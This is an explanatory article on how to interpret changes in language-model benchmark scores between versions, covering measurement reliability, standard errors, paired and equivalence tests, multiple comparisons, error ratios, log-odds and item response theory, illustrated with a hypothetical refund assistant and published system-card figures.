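# Interpreting changes in benchmark scores between model versions

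## What is compared when two versions of a model take the same test?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. Companies that develop language models run the same benchmarks on successive versions of a model and publish the scores side by side. A higher score does not show, without other kinds of evidence, that the newer version is more reliable or that it is safe, though readers often draw these conclusions.

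*Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), uses "evaluation" for a single set of tests. It notes that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing.

### A test for a refund assistant

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer return requests. The shop's staff write 100 test cases. In one, a customer wants a refund for a kettle bought 35 days ago for $40. The shop's policy gives a full refund within 30 days and half the price from day 31 to day 60, so the right answer is $20.

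Each of the 100 cases is an item. The prompt is the text the model receives, which consists of the policy, the customer's message and an instruction to state the amount due. The item also includes the correct amount, which is not in the prompt.

A grader then decides whether each answer passes. For refunds, the grader can be a short program that compares two amounts. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes two alternatives, another model or a person. The shop would need one of these to test courtesy, which a program can't check by matching numbers. That grader would work from a rubric, a written list of what an answer must contain to earn each mark.

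The score is the share of items a version passes. If $g_i$ is 1 when the answer to item $i$ passes and 0 when it fails, the score on $n$ items is $\frac{1}{n}\sum g_i$. For example, if the old version passes 80 of 100 items and the new version passes 86, their scores are 80% and 86%.

A product name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes "chat-latest" as a name that points to the newest model in ChatGPT's paid plans. OpenAI moved it to a new model on November 24, 2026 and promises to keep moving it. A shop that tested "chat-latest" in October and again in December would have tested two different models. A comparison therefore has to name two snapshots, which are dated, unchanging versions of a model. Published comparisons can have a similar problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the developer's report on the model's tests and safeguards,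 notes that the figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the figures at launch.

The staff reuse the same 100 items because new ones might happen to be easier, which would raise the score with no change in the model. The grader should stay the same for a similar reason. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that scoring criteria, rubrics and graders should always match. It is less strict about prompts, because a wording that suits one model may suit another badly. A tester who wants to know what each snapshot can do at its best may give each the prompt that works for it, but one who wants to know what happens when the shop swaps snapshots and changes nothing else should keep the prompt the same.

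Developers rerun tests for two main purposes, which require different items. Anthropic recommends hard items, with a low initial pass rate, to measure whether a system is improving. To detect damage, it recommends items the system already handles, where the pass rate should be near 100% and any drop suggests that a change has broken something. Anthropic also says that having a test ready shortens the decision to switch models from weeks to days.

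### Two meanings of "reliable"

Engineers and test designers both talk about reliability, and they mean different things by it.

Model reliability is how consistently a model does what its users require. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, uses an international standard's definition: a reliable system performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. For the refund assistant, this means customers get the right refund every day, however they phrase the request. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) splits reliability into four parts for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools: whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it copes with altered conditions, whether its stated confidence matches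 its results, and how much damage its failures do.

None of these can be inferred from a score. For example, two snapshots could both average 80% over repeated runs of the refund test, with one passing the same 80 items every time and failing the other 20, and the second passing every item four times out of five. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by taking each item's pass rate $p$, computing $(2p-1)^2$, and averaging over the items. The result is 1 when outcomes never vary and 0 when every item passes half the time. The first snapshot gets 1 and the second gets $(0.6)^2 = 0.36$. The difference matters to the shop because, with the first snapshot, it could learn what the 20 failed items have in common and send such requests to a clerk, but with the second it would not know which requests to send.

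Measurement reliability is a property of the test. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) defines it broadly as the consistency of observed scores over replications of a measurement procedure. If the new snapshot is run on the 100 items again, it may score 84% instead of the earlier 86%, even though the model has not changed. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and some variation remains even when the tester sets that randomness to zero. Test theorists call the average over all possible repetitions the true score, and the difference between the true score and any single result is measurement error.

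The tester decides what counts as a repetition. They could run the same items on another day, write a second set of items to the same specification, or use a different grader. *Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018) lists the corresponding options for school and professional examinations: occasions of testing, editions of the test, and raters. Each choice defines a slightly different true score and includes different errors, so a claim that a benchmark is reliable is incomplete unless the tester says what varied.

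The word "true" is misleading here. Suppose the staff entered the wrong refund for five items. A snapshot that works out those five refunds correctly loses the same five points on every run, so its score is consistently wrong. Lee and Harris count such systematic faults as threats to validity (the soundness of what people conclude from the score), which reliability statistics do not capture. A benchmark can therefore have excellent measurement reliability and return 40% on every run for a refund assistant that no shop should use.

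Trustworthiness is wider than either kind of reliability. NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, including security, privacy and fairness, and treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the others. An assistant that always gets the refund right but includes another customer's home address in the reply is reliable at its task but not trustworthy. In the same framework, safety means not endangering life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. An assistant that answered every message by telling the customer to telephone the shop would be safe but useless, so a safe system isn't necessarily reliable. A reliable system can also be unsafe if its rare failures are bad enough. Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" more narrowly, for limits on the damage an agent does when it fails, and they leave it out of their overall reliability average because averaging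 would hide rare disasters.

### Four claims that readers draw from a higher score

The people who read test reports include business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. They tend to want an answer about a job. What they have is 80% and 86%. Between the two lie four claims, each stronger than the one before:

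1. The new snapshot did better on these items.
2. It would do better on similar items.
3. It fails less often in use.
4. It fails rarely enough for someone to trust it with a given job.

Educational testing has long used a similar sequence of claims. The measurement theorist Michael Kane splits the path from a test result to a decision into scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision, a scheme that *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) applies to AI benchmarks. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on simulation-based testing, lists evidence for these steps, including well-tested item wording and trained raters for scoring, the way testers sampled the items and how many they used for generalisation, and the authenticity of the test setting for extrapolation. Kane's steps don't match the four claims exactly, because even the most modest claim depends on his scoring step. If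 the grader makes mistakes, six more passes need not mean six more correct refunds. But the same general rule applies, which Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) state in *Measurement to Meaning*: the wider the gap between what someone measured and what they claim, the stronger the evidence has to be.

The claim that the new snapshot did **better on these items** is about past results on 100 particular cases. The evidence for it is the two scores, plus a record showing which snapshots were tested, under what settings, and that the items and grader were the same. With this evidence, the shop can say that the new snapshot passed six more items. To say that it would pass more of them again tomorrow, the shop also needs some idea of the measurement error.

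The shop hopes that a version that does better on the kettle item will also do better on similar items its staff could have written but didn't. NIST's *New Report*, an announcement from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of questions like them. Here, benchmark accuracy is the average of $g$ over the 100 items, and generalized accuracy is the expected value $E[g(X)]$ for an item $X$ drawn from that universe. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate because the choice of items adds uncertainty.

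Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together justify the step. The items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them; they must be independent draws from a single population; and there must be enough of them. They add that weaker versions are sometimes enough. The refund test meets the second condition poorly, because staff who write down the awkward cases they remember are not drawing from any population. "Similar items" then means something like "whatever the same staff would have written next". A result about those items may still be useful, but it is narrower than the phrase "similar items" suggests.

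A claim that the new version fails less often in use is about more than its test answers. Real customers attach photographs, mention two orders in one message, or leave out the date of purchase. The assistant looks up orders in a database that was not part of the test, and a clerk may correct its answer before any payment is made. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) separates four things that readers easily confuse: answers on a benchmark, outputs of a product built on the model, work after human review, and the consequences that follow. A benchmark score measures only the answers.

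The evidence for this claim therefore has to come from use, or from test cases that occur in the same proportions as in use (a representative sample). The scoring also has to measure the quality that matters to the shop (construct validity). Reynolds warns about combining separate studies to produce such evidence. One study may show that the new snapshot does better on refund questions in general, and another that refunds are correct after a clerk reviews them. Both findings can be sound, but if the clerks in the second study were checking a different product, the findings can't be combined to support the claim, even though both concern refunds.

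### Better, and good enough

All three claims so far are comparisons. "Fewer failures" is true whether wrong refunds fall from one in ten to one in eleven or to one in a million. To claim that a snapshot fails rarely enough for a job, we need an estimate of its failure rate.

A comparative score shows how one test taker did against another on the same items, while an absolute rate is how often a failure occurs in a stated population of real uses. Suppose a teacher tests two children on the 20 words that last year's class misspelled most. Ana gets 12 right and Ben gets 9. These comparative scores show that Ana did better than Ben on those words, but they don't mean she will misspell eight of every 20 words in letters to her grandmother. She may misspell only one word in 200, because such letters contain few words like "rhythm". Someone would have to read her letters to find that absolute rate.

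OpenAI publishes both kinds of number in the GPT-5.5 system card. One benchmark there is a challenging-prompt set, built around cases that earlier models had not yet handled well. On its harassment items, the share of acceptable outputs was 70.6% for GPT-5.1, 81.0% for GPT-5.2, 79.0% for GPT-5.4 and 82.2% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI states that the error rates on this benchmark do not represent average traffic, so the last figure does not mean that GPT-5.5 produces harassment in nearly one out of five everyday answers. From conversations broadly like recent real ones, OpenAI separately estimates that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's conversation turns would be flagged as potential violations of the harassment policy before other safeguards act. GPT-5.5's 17.8% failure rate on the benchmark is hundreds of times higher than that estimate, but the exact ratio means little, because the two methods differ in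 more than the choice of conversations and OpenAI calls the second one experimental and sometimes significantly biased.

Judging whether a model is wrong rarely enough for a job requires its absolute error rate, but the acceptable rate depends on the job. Suppose the new snapshot gets one in 200 real refund requests wrong. A shop with 1,000 requests a day then makes five wrong refunds daily. If a clerk checks every refund before payment, five is probably tolerable. If the money goes out automatically, it may not be, particularly when one of the five is for $4,000 instead of $40. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes the same point, saying that an agent with 90% accuracy may be adequate for work alongside a person but inadequate for work without one.

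So the shop needs to know how often the model fails on its own kind of traffic and how bad those failures are. It also needs to set a failure limit that suits the job, preferably before seeing the results. Where a failure could injure someone, the tolerable rate may be so low that 100 items, or even 10,000, would be too few to show that a snapshot meets it. None of this depends on the old snapshot's score, since the old snapshot may already have been good enough, and the new one may be better but still unfit for the job.

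## When is a difference between two scores more than chance?

The refund assistant's score rose from 80% to 86%. Before interpreting the gain, the shop needs to know how large a gain chance alone could produce. Much of the current advice on this goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), in which Evan Miller of Anthropic applied standard formulas from other experimental sciences to language-model benchmarks.

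### Where chance comes in

Luck affects which items are in the test, how the model answers them, and how the grader marks the answers.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example of how a difference in scores can depend on which questions a test happens to include. Model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52. Neither model ever changes its answers, so running the test again would give the same scores. But model A could easily score higher than model B on another 100 questions of the same kind, because a model's number of correct answers typically varies by about five from one set of questions to the next.

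Most models change some of their answers when they are run again with the same settings. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran the same model twice on 25,282 items with identical settings. The overall score moved by 0.02 percentage points, but 1.3% of the items switched between pass and fail. Part of the cause is rounding in the computer's arithmetic, which can vary with the hardware and with the other requests the computer is processing at the time.

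A model that acts as grader may give different verdicts on the same answers, unlike a program that compares refund amounts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models 50 times which of two answers was better, for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the grader's own majority verdict. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so the rate may be lower when one answer is clearly better. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the uncertainty after ten rounds of grading the same answers was small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking. A single changed mark matters more under strict pass rules. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests AI agents on open research problems, an answer must pass every relevant point of the rubric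 to pass overall, so one changed mark can turn a pass into a fail.

### The standard error of a score and of a difference

A standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a result. If a snapshot passes a share $p$ of $n$ independent items, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 86% on 100 items, the standard error is about 3.5 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, here about 79% to 93%. If the staff kept writing new sets of 100 items and calculating an interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score. The formula covers luck with the items, the answers and the grader, because all three affect the same passes and failures.

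Suppose the shop expands its test to 1,000 items, and the score rises from 90% to 92% between two snapshots. If each snapshot had taken its own set of 1,000 items, the standard error of the difference would combine the two separate errors:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90\times 0.10}{1000}+\frac{0.92\times 0.08}{1000}}\approx 0.0128$$

Dividing the two-point difference by this 1.28-point error gives $z\approx 1.56$. Two equally good snapshots would show a gap at least that large about 12% of the time, a probability called the p-value. By convention, a difference is statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%, which corresponds to a $z$ beyond 1.96 in either direction. The gain is therefore not statistically significant in this unpaired comparison.

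### Why it helps to compare item by item

Both snapshots took the same 1,000 items, however, and the shop can look at how each item came out:

| | New snapshot passes | New snapshot fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old snapshot passes** | 870 | 30 |
| **Old snapshot fails** | 50 | 50 |

The new snapshot gained 50 items and lost 30. The other 920 had the same result both times and contribute nothing to the difference. With $g$ items gained and $l$ lost, the paired standard error is

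$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{g+l-\frac{(g-l)^2}{n}}=\frac{\sqrt{79.6}}{1000}\approx 0.0089$$

The same two-point gain now gives $z\approx 2.24$, which is significant. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points.

Pairing helps because mostly the same items are hard for both snapshots. An unusually easy set of items lifts both scores, so most of that effect cancels in the difference. In Miller's terms, the variance of the difference falls by twice the covariance of the two sets of results. If the results were unrelated, the new snapshot would be expected to gain 92 items and lose 72, for 164 changes instead of 80, and the paired formula would give the unpaired answer of 1.56.

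Kübler and colleagues recommend a version of McNemar's 1947 test, which uses only the changed items. If the snapshots were equally good, each of the 80 changes would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would occur about 3% of the time.

The coin calculation also works on small tests, where the usual formulas can fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the usual error bars tend to be much too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. On the original 100-item refund test, the old snapshot scored 80% and the new one 86%. If the new snapshot gained six items and lost none, the p-value is about 3%. If it gained ten and lost four, the p-value is about 18%. The scores are the same in both cases, so the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the gain is significant.

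A reader who sees only the two scores has to estimate the standard error of the paired difference. After comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang suggests using the standard error of one model's score. In the 1,000-item example, this gives 0.95 points, close to the actual 0.89. The rule is an approximation with exceptions, and Wang's measurements come from tests of correctness and don't account for related items.

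### What repeated runs can and cannot fix

Running each item several times and averaging the results reduces luck in the answers. It does nothing about luck in the choice of items. With $K$ runs per item, Miller writes the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) as

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{E[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

where $x$ is an item's long-run pass rate and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of repeated results on that item. If pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

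Averaging repeated runs can help more when comparing two snapshots, because pairing has already removed much of the noise that comes from the choice of items. Wang uses the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them. An unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Repeated runs matter even more for finding out which items changed. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) compared two versions of a small Llama model. Single runs missed 42% of the items whose pass rates had reliably changed, and 25% of the changes they did show were noise.

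Running 100 items ten times doesn't produce 1,000 independent results, and a tester who enters them in the formula that way will get an error bar that is too small. Miller also advises against lowering the model's temperature (the setting for how randomly it picks its words) merely to make the results steadier. At temperature zero, a model may always get a true-or-false item right if it previously did so 60% of the time, and never if it did so 40% of the time. Its answers to each item stop varying, but the items now differ more from each other. Repeated runs can't average away this variation between items, which triples in Miller's example.

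The uncertainty in a score depends on which kind of accuracy is being claimed. NIST calls accuracy on the test's own items benchmark accuracy, and testers can make its uncertainty as small as they like with enough repeated runs. Generalized accuracy also covers similar items that aren't on the test, so repeated runs can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of items. NIST notes that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The standard errors above are for generalized accuracy and are too large for benchmark accuracy.

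*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the NIST report that sets out this distinction, proposes a statistical model that estimates each item's difficulty together with each language model's ability. On 22 language models and three benchmarks, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it required more assumptions about the data. It also separates variation between runs on the same item from variation between items. The language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. But their results on any one table problem were steadier from run to run, and the table problems differed more from each other. Extra runs would therefore do more to make the logic score precise, and extra items would do more for the table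 score.

### Items that come in groups

All these formulas assume that items are independent, but benchmarks often include related items, such as several questions about one passage or one question in ten languages. A model version that misreads a passage may fail every question about it, so five questions about one passage provide less information than five unrelated questions.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how scores vary when many test problems come from the same templates. The test used school mathematics problems, and those from the same template differed only in details such as the numbers. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from draw to draw. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the shared templates,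 contained the right score only 51% of the time.

The usual correction multiplies the variance by the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of items in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group. Suppose the shop's staff wrote the 1,000 items by wording each of 200 situations in five ways. If the changes between snapshots have a correlation of 0.1 within a situation, the design effect is 1.4. The paired $z$ falls from 2.24 to 1.89, and the gain is no longer significant.

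The size of the correction varies a lot. $\rho$ was about 0.74 for the mathematics templates but about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. Miller found that allowing for groups roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but raised it by only a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test. A test with very few groups contains almost no evidence about how groups differ, so Qiu instead estimates $\rho$ from earlier results on other groups or other models.

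### How many items does a one-point change need?

Testers usually plan for 80% power, meaning that a real change of the chosen size would reach significance four times out of five. For independent pass-or-fail items with one run each, Miller's sample-size formula comes to roughly

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 f}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the change to detect and $f$ is the share of items whose result differs between the snapshots. If 8% of items change, as in the shop's example, detecting one point takes about 6,300 items. If only 2% change, about 1,600 are enough. An unpaired comparison of 90% with 91% would need about 13,500 items for each snapshot.

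Because $\delta$ is squared, detecting a change half as large takes four times as many items. Miller's own example assumes somewhat more variation and requires 969 items to detect a three-point change. The suggestion that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 items is based on this result. Under the same assumptions, detecting a one-point change takes about 8,700 items.

The shop was a little lucky to get a significant result. When 8% of 1,000 items change between right and wrong, a real two-point gain is statistically significant only about 61% of the time.

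Testers can save money by dropping items whose results almost never change. Kübler and colleagues ran one model ten times on a 12,032-item benchmark and removed the nearly half of items that gave the same result every time. The remaining items included 2,116 of the 2,472 that changed when they tested a compressed version of the model. The shorter test detects a decline almost as well, but its percentages no longer describe the original benchmark, because the easiest and hardest items are gone.

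### When a table has many rows

Developers usually report many benchmarks or categories at once, and counting how many each model wins can mislead. Miller illustrates this with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads by about three points on two of three benchmarks, but neither lead is significant, because one benchmark has only 164 items and the other repeats the same questions in several languages. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on the third benchmark, which has 5,000 items, and that lead is significant.

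Testing more categories raises the chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed and a developer tests nine independent categories at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is $1-0.95^9$, or 37%. The simplest safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each category here needs a p-value of about 0.56% or less. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real changes. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles, uses Holm's method. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies to its main tests, is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

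Stricter thresholds make real declines easier to miss, so they are a poor choice when the categories concern safety. Pooling the items across categories can help. Suppose each of nine categories has 200 items, and in each one the new snapshot loses ten and gains six. Each category has a $z$ of about 1, which could easily be chance. Together they have 90 losses and 54 gains, for a $z$ of 3. Kübler and colleagues found in simulations that pooling works best when a decline is spread across many tests. When only one test is affected, it is better to take the largest standardised drop and calculate how often chance alone would produce one that large in any category.

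OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card has a table comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 in nine categories of the challenging-prompt set. GPT-5.5 scored lower in six categories and higher in three. OpenAI says the model performs on par with its predecessor and that for most categories the "regressions are not statistically significant". Six declines out of nine are weak evidence that the model got worse overall, since nine coin tosses give six or more tails about a quarter of the time. But OpenAI does not name the categories in which the decline was significant, and it gives no item counts or error bars with the table.

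The two largest falls, for hate and extremism, were 7.5 points each. OpenAI traced the fall for hate to requests to translate text, which do not break its policies. It does not explain the fall for extremism, from 100% to 92.5%. Whether that fall could be chance depends on the number of test items. Three failures in 40 items would give a p-value of 25%, but chance would essentially never produce 30 failures in 400.

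### Showing that nothing got worse

A new version can be worse even when the fall in its score is "not statistically significant". The phrase means only that the test did not rule out chance, and a test with few enough items can hardly ever do so. In the category with 200 items, ten losses and six gains, the measured fall is two points, and the 95% interval runs from a fall of 5.9 points to a rise of 1.9. With this much variation, the test would miss a real decline of 2.5 points about three times out of four.

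Equivalence testing presumes a meaningful difference until the data rule it out. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest change that wouldn't matter, then runs two one-sided tests, one for a fall that large and one for a rise that large. If both are ruled out at the 5% level, the tester can call the snapshots equivalent within that margin. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie between a fall and a rise of that size. For the 200-item category, the interval runs from a fall of 5.3 points to a rise of 1.3. With a three-point margin, the shop has shown neither that the new snapshot is worse nor that it is equivalent, so it needs more items.

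A statistically significant difference can also fall within the margin. Four models in *NOLLI* did significantly better in one language than in the other, but by at most 4.8 points, inside the 10-point margin. A margin that wide may suit puzzles but would be hard to defend for tests about harassment or self-harm. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) sets its margin in advance at five points because the groups of models it compares differ by 30 to 48 points. It also reports results for margins of three and seven points. Setting the margin beforehand matters because a tester who has seen the scores can always choose one wide enough to include the difference.

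*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examines 16 published claims that a compressed model was about as good as the original. None came with a numerical margin stated in advance.

For a safety category, only a fall matters, so one of the two tests is enough. If 8% of items change and the margin is two points, Singh's planning formula gives about 1,240 items for an 80% chance of success when the snapshots are truly equal. Singh also uses this formula for the two-sided claim, but with 1,240 items both tests succeed only 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 1,700 items. At the same rate of change, a developer who wanted to show that none of nine categories had fallen by two points or more would need at least 1,240 items in each.

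## How large an improvement is a gain of a few points?

A significance test can show that a gain is real without showing that it is large. Suppose one update takes the refund assistant from 50% to 55%, and a later one takes it from 90% to 95%. Both gains are five points, but the first removes a tenth of the errors (50 failures in 100 become 45), while the second removes half (10 become 5).

### What kind of scale is a percentage?

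The psychologist S. S. Stevens, in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), classified scales by how freely someone can change the numbers without changing what they mean. Three of his types matter for test scores:

| Scale | Changes that keep the meaning | Example | Strongest statement it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | B is higher than A |
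| Interval | Adding a constant, or multiplying by a positive one | Temperature in Celsius | C is as far above B as B is above A |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, number of eggs | B is twice A |

A 20-metre rope is twice as long as a 10-metre rope in any unit, but it makes no sense to call 20°C twice as hot as 10°C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

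The number of passed items is a count, and counts form a ratio scale, so a snapshot that passes 80 items passes twice as many as one that passes 40. But *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) argues that percentages don't fit Stevens's types, because they have a limit at both ends. The same change can therefore produce two very different ratios. When a score rises from 90% to 95%, passes increase by about 6% and failures fall by half.

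Whether a ratio between two scores is meaningful depends on what the scores measure. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI calls the faster GPT-5 model nearly three times better than GPT-4o on sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily), with scores of 0.052 and 0.145. The ratio is sound if those scores are shares of sycophantic answers. If they are average grades for how sycophantic the answers were, the ratio is sound only if zero means no sycophancy and the steps between grades are equal.

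The shop has a similar problem, because it cares more about how well the assistant handles refunds than about the count. Suppose 20 of its 100 items depend on the half-price rule and two involve a missing purchase date. A snapshot that learns the half-price rule gains 20 points, and one that learns to ask for missing dates gains two. The difference reflects which items the staff happened to write, and may have little to do with how much each skill matters to customers. The score is therefore at best an ordinal measure of quality. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a 1959 table in which Stevens listed counts as ratio scales but raw scores as ordinal ones.

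Velleman and Wilkinson argue that the type depends on the question, so the same number can belong to both types. They describe a reception where guests received raffle tickets numbered from 1. The winning number, 126, was only a label when used to decide who had won, but one guest treated it as a count, remarking that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room.

Treating scores only as rankings would throw away useful information, an objection that Velleman and Wilkinson trace to the statistician John Tukey. Stevens himself accepted that averaging ordinal scores often gives fruitful results, but he warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. It therefore helps to know how unequal the steps are.

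### Points, error ratios and log-odds

The odds of passing are the number of passes divided by the number of failures, or $p/(1-p)$ for a pass rate $p$. The odds are 9 at a 90% pass rate and 19 at 95%. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and have no upper or lower limit.

| Change in score | Points gained | Share of errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
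| 5% to 10% | 5 | 5% | 0.75 |
| 50% to 55% | 5 | 10% | 0.20 |
| 80% to 86% | 6 | 30% | 0.43 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 50% | 0.75 |

Percentage points are the right summary when every failure does about the same harm and the reader wants to know how much harm the gain prevents in total. If the test items were typical of the shop's 1,000 daily requests, any five-point gain would mean 50 fewer wrong refunds a day.

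The error ratio is better for judging how much correction work remains. A clerk who corrects the assistant's mistakes has half as much work after accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, but still has nine tenths as much after it rises from 50% to 55%. The ratio also matters when a job has many steps that must all succeed. A job with ten independent steps succeeds 35% of the time if each step is right 90% of the time, and 60% of the time if each is right 95% of the time.

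Near the top of the scale, a difference in points can make a large change look trivial. OpenAI tested GPT-5's reasoning model and its predecessor, o3, with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. For prompts about non-violent crime, the share of safe answers rose from 98.5% to 99.5%, so the failure rate fell by two thirds. OpenAI describes the two models as generally on par on these tests. In the same document, it describes the reasoning model's rate of factual errors as 65% smaller than o3's, which sounds like a much bigger improvement but is about the same proportional reduction. However, such ratios are unstable when few failures remain. On 200 items, 98.5% and 99.5% would mean three failures and one.

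Calculating an error ratio also requires a starting rate. Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives automated safety results only as differences from Gemini 3.6 Flash. On one test of text answers, where lower is better, the result rose by 1.17 points. Violations more than doubled if the earlier rate was 1%, but rose by only about 4% if it was 30%. DeepMind reviewed the losses by hand and found that nearly all were false alarms or not egregious.

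Log-odds are suited to comparing gains that start from different scores. They treat passes and failures alike, so a rise from 5% to 10% counts as much as one from 90% to 95%. The choice of measure can change which of two gains looks larger. Between Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, the score on Terminal-bench 2.1, a test of coding through a computer's command line, rose from 78.0% to 85.8%, and the score on Terminal-bench 3.0 rose from 5.4% to 14.9%. The 2.1 gain removed 35% of the errors, and the 3.0 gain removed only 10%. But in log-odds, the 3.0 gain is about twice as large (1.12 against 0.53).

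Log-odds also have drawbacks, since they are infinite at 100% and few readers have a feel for them. Wrong answer keys distort both log-odds and error ratios. For example, if five of the shop's 100 items have the wrong refund on file, a snapshot that scores 95% may have no real errors left. Between 30% and 70%, the choice between points and log-odds hardly matters, because each point changes the log-odds by 0.040 to 0.048, compared with about 0.21 at 95%.

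### Separating ability from difficulty

Item response theory, which educational testers developed for examinations, gives a reason for using log-odds. It predicts each result from the ability of the test taker and the properties of the item. In the two-parameter model, the probability that model $m$ passes item $j$ is

$$P_{mj}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability. The item's difficulty, $b_j$, is the ability at which a model passes half the time. The item's discrimination, $a_j$, sets how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. When $a_j=1$, the log-odds of passing are $\theta_m-b_j$, so a one-unit gain in ability raises the log-odds by one on every item.

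Suppose three successive snapshots have abilities of 0, 1 and 2, and all items have a discrimination of 1:

| | Ability 0 | Ability 1 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Items of difficulty 0** | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| **Items of difficulty 2** | 12% | 27% | 50% |

Ability rises by the same amount each time, but progress seems to slow down on the easier items, where scores rise by 23 points and then 15, and to speed up on the harder items, where they rise by 15 and then 23.

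Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a computer estimates them together from a table of which models passed which items. An item that only the strongest models pass gets a high difficulty, and a model that passes such items gets a high ability. Because the estimate accounts for difficulty, it can place two models on the same ability scale even if they answered different items. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted this statistical model to results from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. For several of the benchmarks, they could then estimate a new language model's full score from about ten items, chosen one at a time to suit its estimated ability.

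The zero point of the ability scale is arbitrary. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) points out that adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. It is therefore meaningless to call one model "twice as able" as another. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) classes such an ability score as an interval scale, a leaderboard rank as ordinal and energy consumption as ratio. Even the equal intervals depend on the S-shaped curve in the formula, because a curve of another shape could fit the same results with the abilities spaced differently.

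### Does the theory suit language models?

The two-parameter model assumes that a single ability underlies results on all items, and that more of this ability always raises the chance of passing. It also assumes local independence, meaning that once ability and item properties are known, the result on one item gives no further information about the result on another. Items that come in groups often violate local independence.

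Language models often violate the assumption of a single ability. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two models whose totals differed by seven correct answers out of 5,761. One was better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction. The two-parameter model can't represent this, because it gives the more able model a higher chance of a correct answer on every item.

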